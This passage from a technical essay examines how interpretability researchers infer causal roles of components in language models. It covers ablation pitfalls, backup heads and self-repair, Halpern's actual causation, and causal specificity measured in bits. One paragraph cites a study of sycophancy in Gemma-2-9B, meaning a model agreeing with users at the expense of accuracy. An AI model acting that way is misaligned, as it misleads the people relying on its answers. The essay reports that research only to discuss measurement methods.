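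Joint necessity does not fully explain the result either. If the two effects add up to 2.244, at least one of them is 1.122 or more, so removing that head alone does more damage than removing both. Removing the other head as well must therefore undo some of the damage. This could happen if a later component depends on the balance between the two. For example, if the output is 10 when A and B are equal and 0 when they differ, removing one lowers the output from 10 to 0, while removing both leaves it at 10.

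The choice of measure can also make components appear to interact. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They measured effects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Removing two heads in layer 22 together had an effect of 0.032, while their separate effects summed to 0.018, and they called the pair synergistic. Another pair in the same layer had a joint effect of 0.004 and separate effects summing to 0.019, and they described those heads as backups for each other. Judged only by whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum, the two labels are reversed.

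However, neither pair needs to interact. When changes are small, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose that removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same small amount, with a divergence of 0.01. If both shifts are in the same direction, removing both heads doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence to 0.04, twice the sum of the separate effects. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel and the joint divergence is 0. Heads that add their contributions can therefore have a ratio of joint effect to sum anywhere from 0 to 2. All six ratios that Jain and colleagues list fall in this range, from 0.161 to 1.740. Measuring the change in a logit difference would have avoided this problem.

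A yes-or-no measure can make components look redundant when they are not. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads often changed the model's answer. In 85.5 percent of the examples where it did, removing any one of these heads alone left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head produced 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

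The paper treats these percentages as measures of redundancy, but simple addition could explain them. If an answer leads by 3 points and ten heads each contribute 0.5, removing one head leaves the answer in the lead and removing all ten does not, even if no head compensates for the loss of another. This fits the paper's report that removing single heads still reduced the answer's lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The percentages show how widely support for an answer is spread across a model's heads, but not whether those heads can replace one another.

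Even with the right sign and a suitable measure, tests of pairs can miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three parts is enough to produce an output of 10, removing one or two of them has no effect. All three parts therefore look irrelevant until someone removes them together.

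## Components that matter although removing them changes little

Removing a component changes nothing if something else then produces the same output. Philosophers distinguish two such situations, and usually illustrate them with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. In simultaneous overdetermination, the two rocks strike together, and either alone would have broken the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not.

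The simplest counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. By this test, neither throw caused the breakage in either situation, because the other throw would have broken the bottle. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two throws in the preemption case, although only Suzy's broke the bottle.

Two attention heads in a network might each supply a name to a later component that responds at full strength to either one alone. Or a later head might supply the name only when an earlier head fails to. In both cases, a researcher who removes one head at a time will see no effect and may conclude that neither head matters.

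### Holding other things at their actual values

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation for single events in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this version, X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if and only if:

1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really occurred.
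2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not occur if X were x′ and everything in W kept its actual value.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. If several are needed, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". The third condition excludes unnecessary variables, so a dropped cigarette and an unrelated sneeze cannot together count as the cause of a fire.

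In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does, even if we hold other facts at their actual values. This result requires separate variables for throwing and hitting, because a description with only the two throws and the breakage would not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

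The same reasoning applies to a primary head with a backup. In this invented example, the outcome is that the network ranks "Mary" above "John", and the backup contributes either 0 or +2.

| Run | Primary | Backup | Everything else | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Backup removed | +2 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Primary removed | 0 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Primary removed, backup held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

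Removing either head alone has no effect. But if a researcher removes the primary head while holding the backup head at 0, its value in the normal run, the network prefers "John". The primary's contribution is therefore an actual cause of the preference for "Mary". The backup's contribution of 0 is not a cause, because changing it to +2 would only strengthen that preference.

Woodward's and Halpern's accounts treat simultaneous overdetermination differently. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Woodward's test for single events lets us suppose that the match was never dropped, so it counts the lightning as a cause by itself. Halpern's definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so it counts the lightning and the match together as a cause, and each as part of that cause. If the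 fire had needed both, Halpern's definition would count each as a cause by itself, so it distinguishes cases that need both factors from cases where one is enough.

This verdict can also change with the choice of variables. If the causal model includes a variable for "the match burned the forest without lightning", one can hold it at its actual value, false, and remove the lightning. The forest then survives, so the lightning counts as a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because someone who includes such a variable evidently cares how the fire came about. Two redundant heads in a network may therefore each be a cause or only part of one, depending on how finely the researcher divides the later computation.

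### Freezing later components

Interpretability researchers test the second condition whenever they freeze later components by overwriting them with their values from the normal run. In path patching, for example, a researcher changes a head's direct contribution to the logits but keeps the later heads frozen. If the logit difference falls, the frozen components are the set W that the definition requires.

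Freezing everything after a component is convenient but can hide the component's effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, freezing the name movers blocks the route by which the S-inhibition heads act. Applying the definition fully requires trying different choices of W. Each of the n variables may belong to X, belong to W or be free to respond, so there are up to 3ⁿ combinations.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified definition to a network's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, rather than to its components. Its program found every minimal cause for problems with up to 28 yes-or-no variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, within three minutes each by ruling out whole groups of combinations at once. It found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 percent of the test cases.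 The 144 heads of GPT-2 small are far too many for an exhaustive search, so researchers need some prior idea of which components to freeze.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that interpretability researchers had taken counterfactual tests for granted and were missing causes in predictable ways. For example, one neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, with both activating a third that predicts country names. If the third neuron's response levels off as its input grows, removing only one detector has little effect on text that contains both kinds of term. Removing it would have a larger effect on text that contains only the kind it detects.

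Mueller also discussed preemption, suggesting that ordinary ablation finds the component that acts first but misses the backup until the first is removed. This is true when the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If the backup compensates for all of it, as in the table above, ordinary ablation finds neither component.

A separate problem is that dependence is not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since without it there would have been no danger. Under Halpern's definition too, ducking is a cause of survival but the boulder is not, because a hiker who ducks when there is no boulder also lives.

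If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C is certain to depend on A when A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller expects single neurons and heads to meet these conditions only rarely, because each receives input from many others and information can usually bypass it. The main exception is the whole residual stream.

A search that keeps only components that affect the final output can miss the steps that produced an important intermediate result. Earlier researchers had looked for the circuit Pythia-70M uses to continue a numbered list. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on a logit difference. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for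 increasing sequences. It also revealed features that respond to numbers in citations, though these may reflect the choice of texts more than how the model counts.

Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components that affect only other components, and using varied text to exclude components that matter for only a few inputs. To find redundant causes, researchers should switch inactive components on as well as active ones off, and intervene on several at once. Since nobody can test every combination, one compromise is to build up a set step by step, each time adding the component with the largest effect. Researchers could first try methods on small networks built with known redundancy.

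The paper acknowledges that, as of 2024, researchers had documented preemption in language models but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Components that promote the same output usually have additive effects, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 have the right structure for overdetermination, but they came from GPT-2 small, and the number found depended on the search program. In larger models, there is much more evidence of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing.

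### Self-repair from 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. To check for overlooked copies of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, they replaced those heads' outputs with averages. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent. They then looked again for heads that directly affected the logits, and labelled the eight with the largest effects as backups. Four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

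Wang and colleagues therefore required a circuit to be complete as well as accurate, meaning that it should keep matching the model when the same components are removed from both. If a model contains two parallel circuits and either is enough for the task, a description of just one fails this test, because removing that circuit leaves nothing in the description while the model still works. Their circuit, including its backups, passed the test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the circuit's logit difference and the model's differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

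They suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred word, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the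 contribution from the attention output of layer 20. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Only some of this came from attention layers taking over. Late MLP layers often lower the score of the model's preferred word, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the word was removed. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". After ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

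Backup and erasure both make a component look less important under ablation than it is, but they work differently. The table puts numbers into a simple model from McGrath and colleagues, in which the output is the sum of the contributions of an earlier component and a later one that responds to it.

| Run | With a backup | With erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Earlier component removed | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
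| Earlier removed, later held at its normal value | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Freezing the later component makes the output fall by 2 in both columns. In the first column, the fall correctly shows that the earlier component produced the normal output. In the second, it is misleading because the two components normally cancel each other out.

Halpern discusses a case with the same structure as erasure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under the definition. This seems wrong, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern handles such cases by giving less weight to comparisons that involve abnormal situations. This is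 little help with networks, because a run in which the earlier component is silent and the later one behaves as if the earlier one were active is abnormal under both backup and erasure. Removing both components distinguishes the two, because the output falls by 2 with a backup and stays the same with erasure.

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that acts in the intact network or with those that compensate after its removal, and suggested that Halpern's work might help. If the compensating components are true backups, then under his definition the responsible component is clearly the one that acted in the normal run.

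Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to ordinary text and to single heads, in several families of models. They measured:

self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Removing the same head could lower the logit by its full contribution at one word and improve the prediction at another.

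Some of the compensation came from rescaling, without any other component responding. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 to that total, and removing the head magnifies the rest by 2 percent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that, in many layers, rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's contribution on average. This is not preemption, because there is no second cause that would act in the head's absence.

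Reduced erasure also contributed, often through a handful of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's lost contribution in over 40 percent of the cases studied. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the words examined.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers improve a running guess at the next word instead of each doing one fixed step. An earlier head that copies the name would then also remove the signal that a name is still needed, and a later head would copy the name only if that signal remained. This fits their finding that the backup name movers began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, they also noticed that the model did not seem to compensate when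 induction heads or previous token heads were removed, which counts against the idea.

### Conditional co-ablation

A paper from July 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turns this behaviour into a method for finding backups. The researcher first chooses a set of primary components. Every other component then receives a score:

score = (effect of removing it once the primaries are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

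The effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its normal probability. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no effect, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A backup scores above 0 because its effect is small at first and larger later, while a component with the same effect in both conditions scores 0.

The paper proves that some backups are invisible to a large class of other methods. The proof uses a network in which q is a signal from the primary, b is the activation of a backup, and n is the activation of an irrelevant component. All three are normally 1, and the output is:

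output = q + (1 − q) × b

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup alone | 1 |
| Irrelevant component alone | 1 |
| Primary alone | 1 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |

In the intact network, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and removing or slightly changing either one has no effect on the output. Any score that uses only these facts about each component must rate the two equally. Once the primary component is gone, removing the backup lowers the output to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

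To show that the primary is an actual cause in this network, a researcher has to freeze the backup's contribution, (1 − q) × b, rather than its activation. Removing the primary raises that contribution from 0 to 1 but leaves the activation at 1, so freezing the activation leaves the output at 1.

The main experiment used the name movers in GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 2.57. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 of this, but setting them to zero lowered the difference by only 0.28. The direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total from the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation by heads. Some of the rest may come from the negative name movers, which would have less to suppress.

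When the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. This is an example of Halpern's second condition, although his definition concerns single runs and these figures are averages. If the outcome is "the difference is at least 2", removing the name movers prevents it only if the backups are frozen. If the outcome is "the right name ranks first", freezing these eight heads is not enough on average, and one would have to freeze other components too.

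The researchers tested whether they could use their score to find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model. Using the effects measured after removing the name movers, without subtracting the earlier effects, gave 0.758. But only four of the method's top eight heads were known backups.

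To test whether any serious damage to the model would bring out the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage from removing them, and in how much their removal changed the output probabilities. With these sets as the primaries, the success rate fell to about 0.40. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because the success rate rose to 0.983 when the researchers kept the normalization at its usual values.

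Observing the intact model identifies backup heads better than the proof might suggest. With nothing removed, ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gave 0.96. The proof does not cover the first ranking, which compares pairs of components. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant, and they share visible features with the heads they replace. However, both rankings require some knowledge of the primaries or the task, and neither can show that a head takes over after a removal.

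The evidence from other models is weaker. The researchers tested eight more models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads (the primaries) along with ten heads chosen by the new score. Performance fell by 1.9 to 22 times as much as when the ten heads were random. But the best standard score from the intact model did about as well on average (6.86 times the random loss, compared with 6.70 for the new score). A large loss also does not show that the chosen heads were backups, since they may have been important all along. This matters especially for induction heads, which Rushing and Nanda thought were not repaired.

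A more direct test removed the primary heads in GPT-2 small, then measured how much performance fell when each head was frozen. Across four kinds of primary head and three forms of prompt, the new score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is good at finding the known backups, but there is little evidence yet that it finds unknown ones equally well.

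### Is a dormant backup an actual difference maker?

Under Waters's definitions, whether a component is an actual or only a potential difference maker depends on the population. If a backup component contributes 0 in every normal run on a set of prompts, copying its contribution from one run to another changes nothing, so it accounts for none of the variation in the output. It is still a cause in Woodward's sense, because changing its contribution would change the output if the primary component were removed. In this population of runs, it is therefore only a potential difference maker.

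Suppose a researcher adds runs in which the primary, the backup or both have been removed. The output fails only when both are missing. Copying the backup's removed state into a run that lacks only the primary therefore makes the output fail, so the backup is an actual difference maker in this larger population of runs. The researcher has created the variation, as a geneticist does by disabling a gene.

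The backup name movers can also be actual difference makers without any such experiment. They already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference on the indirect object prompts, and if that contribution varies between prompts, they account for a little of the variation in the logit difference. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, some of these heads copy names during normal processing. "Backup" describes what they do on one narrow set of sentences, and a researcher who started from other text might have called them name movers.

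Swapping in the primary's value from another run can reveal its effect when zeroing it does not. In the simple backup model of McGrath and colleagues, the backup supplies the full normal contribution whenever the primary's value is wrong. Suppose the primary contributes 2 in one run and −1 in another. Zeroing it in the first run leaves the output at 0 + 2 = 2, but copying in its value from the second changes the output to −1 + 2 = 1. The primary is thus an actual difference maker across these runs even though removing it has no effect. In a real network, the result would depend on whether the backups respond to a wrong name as they do to a missing one.

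## Switches and dials: how finely a component controls the output

A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker. If people use both, both are actual difference makers, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among many stations. Philosophers say the dial has more causal specificity. Components of a network can differ in the same way. Removing them one at a time does not reveal this difference, because the output can fail whether the missing component was a switch or a dial.

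### From influence to specificity

The idea goes back to David Lewis's *Causation As Influence* (2000). For Lewis, an event C influences an event E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would have led to correspondingly different versions of E, though some of the versions of E may be the same. He wanted to explain why Suzy's throw breaks the bottle when Billy's rock is right behind hers. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have broken a little earlier or into different pieces, whereas similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Weber points out that the changes have to be small, because Suzy cannot delay the breakage beyond the moment when Billy's rock arrives.

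Lewis used influence to separate causes from everything else. Woodward (2010), in *Causation in biology*, used it to compare causes with one another. He replaced events with variables and dropped the requirement that the changes be small. In his version, C has fine-grained influence over E to the extent that:

1. C and E each have many possible values.
2. Each value of C leads to the same value of E every time, or nearly so.
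3. Not too many values of C lead to the same value of E.
4. Most values of E result from some value of C.

All four conditions concern what would happen under interventions on C. A good tuning dial satisfies them all. A power switch fails the first because it has only two values, but it satisfies the other three. A faulty dial that jumps to a random station fails the second. The relation between mRNA and protein does not quite meet the third, since several triplets of bases code for the same amino acid.

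Woodward also uses "specificity" to mean how close a causal relation comes to the ideal of one cause with one effect. A switch wired to a single lamp is specific in this sense even though it has only two settings, while a dial that adjusts the heating in forty flats is not, however finely it is marked.

### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure of fine-grained influence based on information theory. It is the mutual information between interventions on the cause X and the resulting values of the effect Y:

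specificity of X for Y = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about Y when interventions set X at random. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the value given to X is known. Both are measured in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit of uncertainty, and eight have 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Using interventions rather than observations excludes mere correlations. For example, a barometer's reading normally carries information about storms, but it carries 0 bits when someone sets it by tossing a coin.

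Suppose one component of a network, the selector, picks one of eight answers, and another, the gate, determines whether the network outputs that answer or a blank. If the gate is always open and the selector takes its eight values equally often, the output has 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the selector's value removes all of it, so the selector's specificity is 3 bits. If the selector stays at one value and the gate is open half the time, the output is equally likely to be that answer or a blank, so the gate's specificity is 1 bit.

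The figures change when both components vary independently:

| Runs with the gate open | Gate | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 2.70 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 3.00 bits |

In the second row, the output is blank half the time and each answer has a probability of 1/16, so the total uncertainty is 2.5 bits. Knowing that the gate is closed removes all the uncertainty, and knowing that it is open leaves 3 bits, so an average of 1.5 bits remains and the gate accounts for 1 bit. Knowing the selector's value leaves 1 bit, because the output could still be that answer or a blank, so the selector accounts for 1.5 bits. In the first row, the gate scores higher than the selector because the selector rarely affects the output.

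Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. We can use the frequencies found in an actual population, which gives the actual specificity, or give all the possible values equal weight, which gives the potential specificity. Any component that never varies has an actual specificity of 0. For example, if the gate is open on every prompt, its actual specificity is 0 bits and its potential specificity is 1 bit.

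However, a component can score 0 and still make a difference. In the exclusive-or example, patching the other value of a into any run changes the output. But if b is 0 or 1 equally often, the output is too, whatever the value of a, so a scores 0 bits. The measure describes how much control a component has when the rest of the network varies freely, so it can miss control that depends on another component.

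The choice of distribution matters in biology too. Weber notes that, by this measure, actual variation in how cells splice their RNA can be more specific than actual variation in DNA. Suppose a cell splices the RNA from one unchanging gene in 256 equally common ways. The splicing has an actual specificity of 8 bits for the finished RNA, and the gene's sequence has 0. But a stretch of 300 bases could have 4³⁰⁰ different sequences, so its potential specificity for the first RNA copy is 600 bits. Waters's case for DNA rests on such potential variation, and Weber thinks it also guides biologists.

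Sometimes no single component acts as a dial. Three components could together select one of the eight answers if each halved the options, like the digits of a binary number. Each would have 1 bit of specificity, and the three together would have 3. Griffiths and Stotz, who argued that cells control their products by combining regulatory factors, call this distributed specificity. They also call each of these factors causally specific, but *Causal selection in context* disputes this, because a factor with only a few states does not control the product finely just by belonging to a combination that does.

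Bourrat argues in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that the information measures proposed so far mostly capture only one of the two concepts called specificity. His alternative, variation of information, adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. It is 0 when cause and effect match one to one. For example, if a dial has 16 equally likely positions and each of 8 stations is received at two neighbouring positions, the dial carries 3 bits of information about the station, but knowing the station leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the dial's position. A light switch carries only 1 bit but leaves no uncertainty in either direction. The dial therefore gives finer control, although the switch comes closer to a one-to-one relation.

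### What an experiment with two values can show

An experiment that gives a cause only two values can measure at most 1 bit of specificity. *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity* (Weber, 2006) describes an early experiment with this limit. In the 1950s, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat separated tobacco mosaic viruses into RNA and protein, then combined the RNA of a strain called HR with the protein coat of a more common strain. Antiserum against the common strain largely neutralized these hybrid viruses, while antiserum against HR did not affect them. But when the hybrids infected plants, the new viruses had HR coats. The RNA had determined the protein, and the old coat had not been copied to any appreciable extent.

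Fraenkel-Conrat's experiment is close to patching, since he took one component from a donor and left the rest as it was. Weber represents the cause as a variable with two values, HR and non-HR RNA, and the effect as a variable whose values are two kinds of coat. Francis Crick considered the work the most direct evidence then available that RNA determines the sequence of proteins. But the swap alone was equally compatible with RNA that switched on one of two ready-made processes. Only evidence from many different RNA sequences could show that the RNA worked as a dial.

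Patching between a single pair of prompts has the same limit. To tell a gate from a selector, a researcher could take eight prompts with eight different answers and patch the component between every ordered pair (8 × 7 = 56 patches). If the component is a selector, every patch changes the answer to the donor prompt's. If it is a gate that is open on all eight prompts, no patch changes the answer. Ablation could not distinguish the two, because closing the gate and deleting the selector's information both prevent the right answer.

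Biologists draw a related distinction between instructive and permissive causes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses measures of causation to explore Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this distinction. For instance, a protein may trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a protein permissive because its presence works as a simple switch, however complicated the result is.

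### The transistors of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how misleading switches can be in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers already understood completely. In one experiment, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

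| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 | 45% |
| None of the games started | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two of the games failed | 385 | 11% |

Some of the 385 transistors were necessary for only one of the games. A neuroscientist who found a brain area necessary for only one behaviour might call it the area for that behaviour, and by the same reasoning the chip would contain Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none is devoted to a game.

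A transistor can still be necessary for only one game if that game, while starting, uses an operation that the others do not. If researchers tested a fourth game that needed the same operation, the transistor would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong, even though the chip had not changed. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary might also matter for other programs, or for later stages of the same games. How closely a component seems tied to one effect therefore depends on which other effects the researcher tests.

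Waters's distinction gives another reason why these transistors do not explain the games. The intact chip has the same transistors whichever game it runs, so their presence cannot account for the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall. The program accounts for that difference, and it gives fine control over the output because changing its instructions can produce a vast range of games. The transistors' on-off states vary from moment to moment, but deleting a transistor tests whether the chip works without it, not how those states affect the picture on the screen.

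### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Researchers can test more directly for Woodward's ideal of one cause with one effect by measuring what else changes when they patch a component. In 2024, Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built RAVEL, a benchmark for this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and main language.

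Suppose a researcher has found a direction in the activations that is meant to carry a city's country, and patches it from a prompt about Tokyo into prompts about Paris. The network's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The benchmark scores how often the chosen attribute changes to the donor's value and how often the other attributes stay the same, then averages the two scores.

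The average needs a baseline, because two useless procedures would score 50 percent in an ideal case:

| What the researcher patches | Country changes | Other attributes stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everything the network represents about the city | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the country | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows why a successful patch alone is weak evidence that a component is devoted to countries. It also excludes the whole residual stream, which fully accounts for any output, because patching the whole stream changes every attribute at once.

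Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding such directions in Llama 2 7B. A version of distributed alignment search, trained simultaneously to change one attribute and preserve the rest, did best, ahead of methods that used sparse autoencoders or selected individual neurons. A 2025 successor, *MIB*, includes RAVEL's task among several others and uses newer models. Distributed alignment search again did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

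These comparisons favour methods trained on the same kind of patch that the benchmark uses to score them. RAVEL limits this advantage by testing on cities or sentences absent from training. But a high-scoring direction could still work through a dormant pathway, like the one Makelov and colleagues found on the indirect object task.

A low score is also ambiguous. If a network works out a city's continent from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. The country component would score lower for changing the continent, even though it is the component the researcher was looking for. Holding the later continent component at its normal value would show whether the country component affects the continent answer only through that later component.

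### Too many dials

A cause can seem to give fine control if we allow it any value. Weber therefore objects to using Woodward's measure to single out genes, since someone who kept changing the tRNAs could make any protein from the same mRNA.

Weber relies on biologically normal interventions instead of restoring Lewis's requirement that the changes be small. That requirement might separate mRNA from tRNA, because making a different protein takes either one new mRNA molecule or many new tRNAs, perhaps a fresh set after each amino acid. Weber rejects this approach because the difference may not matter to an explanation. Lewis needed small changes to separate Suzy's throw from a rival cause that would have broken the bottle anyway, but mRNA and tRNA are not rivals, because a cell needs both. Another reason is that it is unclear how to measure the size of a change or count interventions.

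The objection is at least as strong for neural networks, where a researcher can write any numbers into an activation. A component might have the same activation on every prompt, while its output feeds into the logits of thousands of words. Its actual specificity would be 0, but a researcher might make the network produce any of those words by writing in large enough values, which would give the component a potential specificity of ten bits or more. Many components would look like dials by this standard. Restricting the replacements to activations that occur on real prompts excludes this component, and serves the same purpose as Weber's restriction to natural changes.

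An earlier version of *Causal selection in context*, first posted in 2023, raises a different doubt by applying the point about biased samples to fine control. It argues that fine control appears in many successful explanations because genetics has been so successful, which does not show that fine control is valuable in itself.

A defender could answer that fine control made genes useful as tools, and that genetics spread because the tools worked. The paper gives three replies:

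- Some of the most important tools do not rely on fine control. A knockout uses the DNA sequence to find a gene, but then only turns the gene off.
- Geneticists set out to explain whole traits before they had tools for altering chosen sequences. In 1927, Hermann Muller was already speculating that mutations caused by X-rays would lead to control over human traits.
- Biologists prized specificity before Crick connected it with sequences. The word then described molecules that react with only one or a few others, and this probably encouraged the search for specificity in genes.

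The 2025 version adds that other properties may appear less often for reasons unrelated to their value. This is a sound objection to counting examples, but fine control is useful regardless of how often it appears. For example, a listener needs a radio's dial to choose a particular station, though the switch is enough to silence it.

The same bias could affect research on networks. Questions about a city's country or language have short answers that a program can check, which makes them convenient for a benchmark. Tone and the quality of an argument are much harder to score, so a shortage of known dials for them would be poor evidence that networks lack such dials.

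## What an attribution predicts about new prompts, editing and steering

A researcher who finds that an attention head makes a difference on 500 prompts usually wants to predict what it does on other prompts, or to use it to change what the model writes. But any attribution may fail on new prompts. For example, a direction that works on prompts about Paris may not work on prompts about other cities.

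### Stability when the prompt changes

Woodward calls a causal relation stable to the extent that it would still hold under different background conditions. The link between Suzy's throw and the broken bottle is stable in this sense. For a model component, the background is everything else in the run, and a new prompt changes nearly all of it.

A component can stop making a difference on new prompts either because it stops varying or because the output stops depending on it. Suppose the output is 10ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. If a and b are both 1 on every new prompt, a accounts for no variation in the output, but setting it to 0 would still lower the output by 10. If b is 0 on every new prompt, changing a has no effect. Swapping the value of a between the new runs has no effect in either case, so a researcher has to copy in both values of a from the old prompts to tell the two cases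 apart.

### Circuits on other versions of a task

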